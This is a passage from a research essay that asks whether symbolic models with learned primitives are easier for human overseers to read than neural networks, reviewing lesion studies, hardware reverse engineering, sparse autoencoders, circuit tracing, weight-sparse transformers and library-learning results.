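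Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing". One input pushes it to become active, and its link to itself holds it back. Without that link, the neuron dominates the other actions, so the player stands still and gets shot. Removing the whole neuron prevents this.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore measured each part's contribution across many combinations of damage. They put the parts in random orders and calculated

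$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\big[v(S_r \cup \{i\}) - v(S_r)\big]$$

Here R is the set of orders, S_r contains the parts that come before part i in order r, and v is the network's score when only the listed parts work. The result, called a Shapley value, is the average number of points that part i adds. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most influential neuron.

The method takes a lot of computation. Nineteen neurons already allow 524,288 combinations, so Fakhar and Hilgetag relied on 1,000 random orders. The chip has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, before counting larger groups. Fakhar and Hilgetag also stress that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. To explain the odd result, they had to study the network's activity, and knowing which action each output neuron stood for helped.

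Removing a part that matters can also have little effect, because other parts do the same job. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with readable logic units, one of which separates function words from content words. Switching off this unit barely changed the model's predictions, because training had spread the same information over many units. The paper recommends removing a feature from all the units that carry it at once.

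The result of a test can also depend on when it is done. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, disturbed transistors on the same chip and recorded which others changed within half a clock cycle. Disturbing transistor 452 affected a large number of others at one moment, but few or hardly any at two earlier ones. Someone who tested it only once could have concluded that it was vital or that it was idle.

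### Engineers who read circuits without names

Hardware security engineers regularly work out what unlabeled parts of a chip do. A company that sends its chip design to an outside manufacturer may want to check that nobody has added a malicious circuit. As *I see an IC* (2024) explains, analysts first extract a netlist, a list of all the logic gates, memory elements and connections between them. They then try to identify the design's higher-level structure.

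A netlist resembles a fully unfolded library of functions. The analyst knows what every gate does, since each computes a small function such as AND or NOT, but the intermediate concepts are gone. The analyst must recover them by recognizing that one group of gates is an adder and another a counter. Defined primitives save an overseer part of this work because the learner has already grouped the pieces, though perhaps not as a person would.

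People can work out what a circuit does, even in commercial hardware. *REVERSIM* (2023) cites a case study in which Klix and others recovered a proprietary signal-processing algorithm from a programmable chip in the iPhone 7. But it also notes that automated methods often work best on netlists produced from designs that researchers already understand well. *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research, describes manual analysis as very slow and says that experts still have to interpret and validate what the tools find. Almost all the methods in one major branch of this research also assume an error-free netlist, which is unrealistic for a circuit reconstructed from a physical chip.

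There is little research on how engineers reverse-engineer hardware. *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes* (2021) followed eight people through a realistic task after 14 weeks of training and compared them with one expert. The results suggest that working memory affects how efficiently people solve such problems, but eight participants are too few to establish this. According to the study, analysts of large netlists usually have a narrower goal than understanding everything. Someone looking for a malicious circuit can ignore a component once it is clearly an adder. An overseer with a specific worry can likewise skip components that are clearly unrelated to it.

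### Rebuilding a circuit from its pins

*ChiProgramBench* (Gou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it helps AI agents to know what a component is for. The researchers simulated 18 circuits, including processors, an image decoder and a motor controller, and hid their insides. The agents could send signals to a circuit's pins and read the results, and they had six hours to build a replacement. In half of the 432 trials, most pins had only numbers for names. In the other half, the researchers also told the agents the circuit's purpose and each pin's role.

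| | Numbered pins | Purpose and roles given |
|---|---|---|
| Replacements that passed every hidden test | 12.0% | 14.8% |
| Average share of tests passed, weighted by length | 24.6% | 30.9% |
| Median number of tool calls that drove the pins | 57 | 44 |

The benefit of the description varied widely. It raised the average score by 39 percentage points for a memory controller but made little difference for two other circuits. With numbered pins, agents first had to find out, for example, which input set the length of a transfer, whereas the description let them start from meaningful requests. The two strongest agents needed the description less and gained only about 3.5 points. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra rose from 74.3 to 77.9 percent, and the one based on Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 64.5 to 68.0 percent.

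These numbers may understate the value of knowing a circuit's purpose. The circuits come from public designs, and Gou and colleagues acknowledge that agents may remember them. An agent that recognized an image decoder from its behavior would have worked out the purpose for itself.

The agents could also always get the expected output from the original circuit. They only had to copy its behavior, not judge whether it was good, yet most attempts failed. Unlike f8, these circuits have memory, so an output can depend on everything since the last reset, and no practical number of tests covers every history.

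Sixteen replacements scored above 99 percent but failed at least one hidden test. In one run on a network circuit, the agent did 26 experiments and found no mismatch, but the hidden tests showed that a signal announcing the start of a message never came on. Gou and colleagues conclude that agents tend to repeat ordinary cases and rarely construct cases where two plausible explanations predict different outputs. A wrong name is hard to refute for the same reason. The label "ancestor" on the parent relation fits every parent and child, so it takes a case such as a grandparent and grandchild to show that the label is wrong.

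### Variables that predict well and have no name

Humans designed all the chips, so each working part once had a name. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, let a machine find its own variables without supplying any physics. One of their test cases was a double pendulum, an arm that swings from the end of another arm. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle and rotation speed of each arm.

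Given only video, a neural network learned to predict the next images through a compressed internal code. A geometric method then estimated how many independent quantities the code contained, and a second network reduced the code to that number of variables. The estimate for the double pendulum was about 4.7, which the researchers considered close enough to four.

They then tried to identify the four variables by comparing them with familiar quantities. Two roughly followed the angles of the arms. The other two didn't match the speeds, the energies or any combination the researchers tried, although the system predicted the motion well.

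A machine's variable could lack a name even though every physicist knows the quantities it combines. If two numbers a and b describe a state, then a + b and a − b describe it equally well, just as the two states of the hidden node H can be swapped without changing any prediction. Testing a variable in isolation would mean changing it alone and looking at the resulting image. If the variable is a mixture, both arms may move at once, and no ordinary word will fit.

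For the double pendulum, at least the number of variables has a textbook answer. Chen and colleagues also filmed flames in a fireplace and estimated that describing them takes about 24 variables, but nobody knows the right number. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) reports that three variables can replace the velocity at every point in describing a fluid's flow past a cylinder. An overseer can check such a claim by testing how well the variables predict new footage, without knowing what they stand for. The same kind of check is available for any predictive model.

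### Why some attempts succeed

The engineers knew what to look for, an advantage that Jonas and Kording deliberately gave up. Jonas and Kording write that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. They did know, but their methods didn't use that knowledge.

Wang and Kording later measured how much knowing a similar system helps. They trained a neural network on recordings from half of the chip's transistors and the true influences between them, then had it find the influences in the other half from recordings alone. For Donkey Kong, it reached an average precision of 0.48, while the best standard methods reached 0.13. But the network learned only which transistors affect each other, and a person would still have to work out what they are for. It also needed thousands of correct answers to learn from, which nobody has for a domain people don't yet understand.

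Chip designers also build adders and registers as separate units with few inputs, so a tester can isolate each one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that neural networks don't divide naturally into such units. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers first have to decide what counts as a part. By contrast, a primitive's definition sets its boundaries and lists its inputs. This is probably the largest advantage explicit structure gives a tester, although a primitive that a learner invented only to fit a template may still be awkward to study.

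When a test has no expected answer, knowing the purpose of what is being tested helps people judge the result, and they may know the purpose of a whole system without knowing that of its parts. The company with the office building can replace f8 with a constant 0, see that the system now calls the guard whenever the side door opens, and judge that behavior without deciding what f8 stands for. The original system also lets people in on Sunday mornings without an alarm, but the company will notice this only if somebody thinks to test a Sunday.

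## Whether the advantage over neural networks survives size and unfamiliar domains

Most of the symbolic components that people have managed to read were tiny. The rules for "exothermic" fit on one screen, and f8 has only 24 possible inputs. Comparing them with a neuron from a language model is unfair because the language model can do far more. A fair comparison would give overseers equal time to study a symbolic model and a neural network that perform equally well on the same hard domain.

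### Blaming the domain

1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* that such a comparison would end in a draw. Networks form internal representations that suit what they learn. One trained on images builds detectors for lines, then curves, then eyes and faces. Text covers far more than images because people can write about anything, even the impossible, so a model that predicts text well has to represent an understanding of the whole world.

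In the post, 1a3orn imagines some other type of model that matches GPT-4's perplexity on all human text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. 1a3orn thinks it obvious that the other model would be no simpler than GPT-4, and predicts with high confidence that it would be very hard to read at first.

1a3orn also doubts that neural networks have a rival. All the generally intelligent systems we know of consist of huge numbers of simple connected units, and networks built from matrices may be the easiest version to study. This is because a computer can copy every weight exactly and the units work in step, whereas biological neurons fire at different times and measuring the strength of even one synapse can be a major undertaking.

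The argument about the domain is good evidence that there is a minimum amount to read, since any model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 must contain a great deal. But a model can be much harder to read than its subject requires. For example, a table listing every grandparent and grandchild in a town gives the same answers as the three-rule program with inv, but a reader would learn the rule from it far more slowly.

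One commenter objected that networks have difficulties of their own, including superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. 1a3orn accepted that the post had made interpretation sound too easy.

Wentworth's point that a network encoded in logic stays hard to read applies here too. In the comments, 1a3orn says it seems possible to convert any network of a common type into an equivalent decision tree (a branching series of tests), though the tree might be enormous. A much smaller symbolic model might exist, but 1a3orn expects that for many tasks, methods that search for trees directly would never find it.

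Another commenter replied with the example of chess. Programmers once wrote the functions that judge positions by hand, using features they understood. These functions worked reasonably well until stronger neural networks replaced them, which shows how hard it is to meet the condition of equal performance.

### The game engine

Byrnes had a similar argument with the commenter who works on probabilistic programming. Byrnes imagined researchers trying to synthesize a program that models the whole world, with millions or even trillions of unlabeled nodes. He said they would be in "huge trouble" over interpretability, and that a deep network would be even worse. The commenter took the comparison with deep networks as a reason to prefer programs, but Byrnes wanted to discuss the possibility that people could read neither by the time such systems reached human-level intelligence.

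The opponent replied that some large symbolic models are already useful and far more readable than neural networks, though they may be too complex for any one person to understand. The examples were the Unity game engine, which simulates a physical world; RenderMan, which Pixar uses to compute how light forms an image; and GLEAMviz, which simulates epidemics. Byrnes did not dispute that such models are useful. He rejected the slogan that any model simple enough to interpret is too simple to be useful, and proposed instead that such a model is too simple to suffice for artificial general intelligence.

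The analogy to software holds for size. A team can maintain software that none of its members fully understands, because someone understands each part, and a programmer who changes how shadows look can usually ignore the code for sound. An overseer needs every part to have a competent reader and the parts to affect each other in few and visible ways.

However, people wrote the engine and named its parts. If someone replaced every name in its source code with a random string, as Wentworth did with the sprinkler network, and deleted the comments and manuals, the program would run as before. Software companies do something like this to keep competitors from reading their code. Skilled engineers can still work out what such code does, but they need much longer.

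People also set the engine's boundaries. Its designers separated shadows from sound because they already thought of them as different things and often gave them to different teams. A learner that minimizes total length isn't guided by those distinctions, and may combine a step from each in one function if the combination recurs.

The subjects of the three programs were also familiar before anyone wrote the code. The opponent says that people learn to write such models as their understanding improves, and admits that program synthesis is only beginning to reproduce this ability. For an invented primitive that matches no human concept, the code would come before the understanding. The game engine is therefore a good counterexample to the view that size alone makes a model unreadable, but it doesn't show that code would make unfamiliar concepts readable.

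### Labels for the insides of a language model

Researchers can also read much more of a neural network than they could when Wentworth wrote his post in 2022. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of a language model's layer, x, as a much longer list of numbers, h, most of which are zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) gives the standard version:

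$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights W and b to minimize

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert h\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes differences between the layer's activity and its reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in h, which keeps most entries of h at zero. Each entry is called a feature. Like the hidden node H, a feature is fitted to data and starts with no name.

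Autoencoders typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), so nobody can inspect them all by hand. A language model usually labels each feature from texts that activate it. A model that has seen only the label then predicts which new texts will activate the feature, and the label's score is the share of correct predictions. As with the label "sibling" in the family example, a useless label can score well if the feature is rarely active, unless the tester balances the sample.

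*C²R* (2026) compared one such judge, GPT-5-mini, with people and found that they agreed 97.3 percent of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. This supports using a machine as the judge, but agreement about whether a label fits some texts doesn't make the label good. *DECODE* warns that models that write labels are prone to unfaithful explanations. It also describes two features that divide mathematical terms between them for no discernible reason. Each looks coherent alone, so testing one feature at a time misses the problem. The title of *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) states that choices in the labeling pipeline dominate the variance in scores, which would make error rates from different studies hard to compare.

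*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a stricter test on single weights, the numbers in a network's matrices. The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to a hundred candidate descriptions of those places as short Python functions, and the researchers kept the best. One weight, for example, affects predictions mainly around words such as "called" and "shouted".

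To score a description f, they removed the weight everywhere except where f applies, and then everywhere except where f doesn't apply. If CE₀ is the normal prediction error, ΔCE the increase when the weight is missing everywhere, and CE_f the error when it works only where f applies, then

$$\mathrm{recovery}(f) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}}$$

"Inverse" is recovery measured with the weight working only where the description f does not apply. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, and a description passes at 0.75 or above. Suppose removing a weight raises the error by 0.010. If the error rises by only 0.002 when the weight works only where f applies, recovery is 0.8. If it rises by 0.009 when the weight works only where f does not apply, inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, so f passes. A description that applies to more than half of all positions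 fails automatically, because the description "always" would otherwise score 1.

The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a description that passed. In the last column, a description passes only if its average over ten new samples of text is reliably high.

| Network | On the text used to write it | On one new sample | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
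| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

In the last network, nearly all the apparent successes fail the strictest test. The two sparse networks, in which training forces most weights to zero, do much better, especially on weights with a large effect on predictions, about a quarter of which pass. But even in these networks, most weights have no reliable short description. A description that passes tells an overseer when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

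### Tracing a single answer

Another approach explains one response at a time. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a replacement model with 30 million features that approximately reproduces the original's activity. For a given prompt, they then graphed how the active features influence one another, removed the weak links and grouped related features by hand.

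In one example, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention confirmed the dependency they had traced in the neural network. The intermediate step, Texas, has a name people know.

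Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, it captures only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The graphs also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph shows that the model picked the option it had marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year.

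When the method works, a trained person can often get the overall picture in an hour or two. The researchers think a safety audit that used it would very possibly miss the computation that mattered. They report "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, which fits 1a3orn's argument, although some of that complexity may come from the network's encoding.

### The same loss with fewer connections

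A direct test of the domain argument would hold the data and performance constant and change only the structure. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They compared these sparse models with ordinary dense ones that predicted code about equally well.

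The comparison used 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. The remaining part, called a circuit, had about one-sixteenth as many connections in the sparse models as in the dense ones.

The two models had learned the same material about equally well, but the sparse model used far fewer connections for each task. This difference should not exist if the domain alone determined how hard a model is to read. The result counts against the strongest form of 1a3orn's claim, at least for simple tasks, and suggests that part of a dense network's opacity comes from how it stores what it has learned. But the number of connections is only a proxy for readability, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Both models were also neural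 networks, so the study doesn't show whether a symbolic model would share the advantage of sparse structure.

The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the place where the closing mark belongs. The researchers took about a day to interpret each of three such circuits. At that rate, one person would need 40 years to interpret ten thousand circuits of this size.

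Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the preceding text. After reading the circuit, the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did fail in this way, and so did dense models of similar ability. Reading the small circuit therefore made it possible to predict a fault in networks that nobody had read, which is useful to an overseer.

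However, the researchers needed a task before they could find a circuit. They thought they might have traced the quotation-mark circuit without one, but probably not the bracket circuit, because its parts have hundreds of other connections. An overseer worried about behaviors nobody has thought of has no task to start from.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and it remains difficult to scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable. Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. A sparse model is therefore easier to read than a dense model that performs equally well, but far weaker than a dense model that uses the same computing power.

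These studies' results can't be combined into one percentage because they count different things: weights, prompts and hand-picked tasks. Neurons are easier to understand than they were, and people can now explain some of a language model's behavior in detail, but most of it still has no tested explanation.

### Whether systems reuse what they invent

Symbolic libraries have their own problem at scale. An invented primitive is worth the effort of learning only if it is reused, and compression guarantees reuse only in programs already written. Many recent systems don't compress at all and instead prompt a language model to write functions that are likely to be useful.

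Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two systems of this type. LEGO-Prover writes mathematical proofs for the Isabelle proof checker and stores lemmas for later use. It learned more than 20,000 lemmas, of which 1,233 reached the component that wrote the final proofs. Only one of those 1,233 appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three.

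The other system, TroVE, writes Python functions for school mathematics problems. It ended up with 15 functions and successfully reused functions three times in 3,201 questions. The reused functions test whether a number is prime and whether it is a perfect square, two concepts mathematicians already have.

Both systems had reported better scores than methods without a library, so something else must have helped. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) found that each LEGO-Prover attempt cost about 6 to 14 times as much as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. The table gives the share of problems solved with three old OpenAI models. Only the first row covers the full test set.

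| Model | No library | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9% | 25.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o (a fifth of the problems) | 23.1% | 29.3% | 23.8% |
| o3-mini (a tenth of the problems) | 19.4% | 27.8% | 15.3% |

With the two stronger models, the library seems to help only when the method using it gets more compute. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about TroVE. A method without a library solved 24 percent of the problems when it got as many attempts as TroVE, which was originally reported to solve 22 percent.

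Mathematics problems may be a poor test, because they vary a lot and standard software already covers what they share. Robot tasks are more repetitive, and recent systems that write code for robots reuse it. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), 391 of 400 trials called at least one learned skill, although they called only 14 of the 27 skills in the library. *ReSkill* (2026) compared functions across ten robot tasks and found that 19 percent were identical to a function in another task. For the four tasks added last, the figure was 39 percent.

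In *SEAR* (2026), coding agents built up robot skills in several independent runs. The final programs used only 16 to 21 percent of the skill files a run had produced, and the most used tenth of skills accounted for 40 to 68 percent of all uses. An overseer could learn much about ordinary behavior by reading that tenth first. The rarely used skills could matter more for safety, since a robot may call them only in unusual situations.

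*SEAR* also reports that independent runs arrived at the same concepts under different names. These concepts probably reflect the task more than chance in any one run, and an overseer who has learned one may recognize it in the next system. But the agents were language models trained on human writing and code, so the agreement may come from that shared training.

Frequent use of a library doesn't show that it helps. *LAGO* (2026) drew 79 to 86 percent of its working components from its library, but according to the paper, this measures retrieval, not causal value. *Test-Time Learning with an Evolving Library* (2026) offers better evidence, because a library shared across problems beat separate libraries for each problem, especially with larger computing budgets.

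Adding to a library can also make a system perform worse. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a robot system called ASPIRE whose success rate on a set of long tasks rose from about 5 percent with an empty library to 30 percent with a full one. On one task, however, success fell from 68 to 26 percent when the library grew from covering 50 training tasks to covering 90. An overseer who approved the smaller library would have to check it again after it grew, much as Byrnes warned about systems that keep learning.

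### The helpers people would have chosen

People also invent building blocks when they solve a series of related problems. If a compressing learner chose the same ones, its library would be fairly easy to read even without names. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 60 people who built black-and-white patterns on a ten-by-ten grid. Participants combined simple shapes using operations such as adding, inverting and reflecting, and could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" to reuse.

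The researchers compared these helpers with those chosen by several programs. One used compression in the style of DreamCoder, and two versions of another relied on the language model GPT-5.2. The measure for a set of helpers H and a set of solutions P was

$$\mathrm{CU}(H,P)=\sum_{h\in H}|h|\cdot\mathrm{occ}(h,P)$$

where |h| is the size of a helper and occ(h, P) the number of solutions that contain it, leaving out cases where it occurs only inside another helper. The compression program chose helpers using only the solutions so far. The researchers then scored everyone's helpers against all the solutions, including later ones.

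The best helper for past tasks may not be the best for future ones. Suppose one pattern has size 8, another has size 5, and each has occurred once. A learner that scores patterns on past tasks chooses the larger one, with a value of 8 against 5. If the smaller pattern returns in the next three tasks and the larger one never does, the smaller one's value rises to 20 while the larger one's stays at 8.

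In the first experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, and both people and the compression program chose nearly the best possible helpers. In the second, the patterns came in groups of four that shared a hidden part. People's helpers were again close to the best possible set, and they were consistently better than the compression program's. In both experiments, people's helpers were better than the language model's.

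Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose helpers for the tasks they expect. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (2026) also notes that existing compression methods repeatedly revisit all the old tasks, whereas people have to decide as they go along. If this is right, a machine can invent unfamiliar primitives even in a familiar domain, using the same shapes and operations a person would, because it chooses them for a different purpose.

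Individual libraries varied, so the researchers pooled them and took the helpers that people created most often, which removes many individual mistakes. The result therefore describes what a group of 30 people tends to choose, and one person might not have beaten the program. The researchers also did not test whether a program built to predict future tasks would choose as people do. They measured how useful the helpers were but did not test whether people could understand the machine's helpers, which would be easy to do with their materials.

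### The comparison nobody has made

No known study compares how well people can read a large symbolic model and an equally capable neural network in a hard domain. *When the World Is the Test Suite*, published in November 2026, lists a related experiment as an open problem. The experiment would store the same knowledge as a program, a written document and a network's weights, with equal data and computing power, and would show which form works best for robots. To learn which form people can oversee, researchers would have to plant the same fault in each version and record who finds it and how long it takes.

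Choosing the domain would be difficult. No symbolic model predicts text as well as a language model, and the domains where symbolic models do compete are often already well understood by people. An experiment in one of those domains would favor explicit structure, because the base vocabulary would be familiar and many of the invented primitives would turn out to be concepts that already have names, such as "parent".

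The existing studies have the same bias. They used Python code, simple stories, school mathematics, household tasks for robots and geometric patterns, all of which people had already organized or designed. Chen and colleagues' videos of flames would be a less familiar subject. Researchers could still confirm that the program and the network predict the next second of video equally well before giving both to readers.
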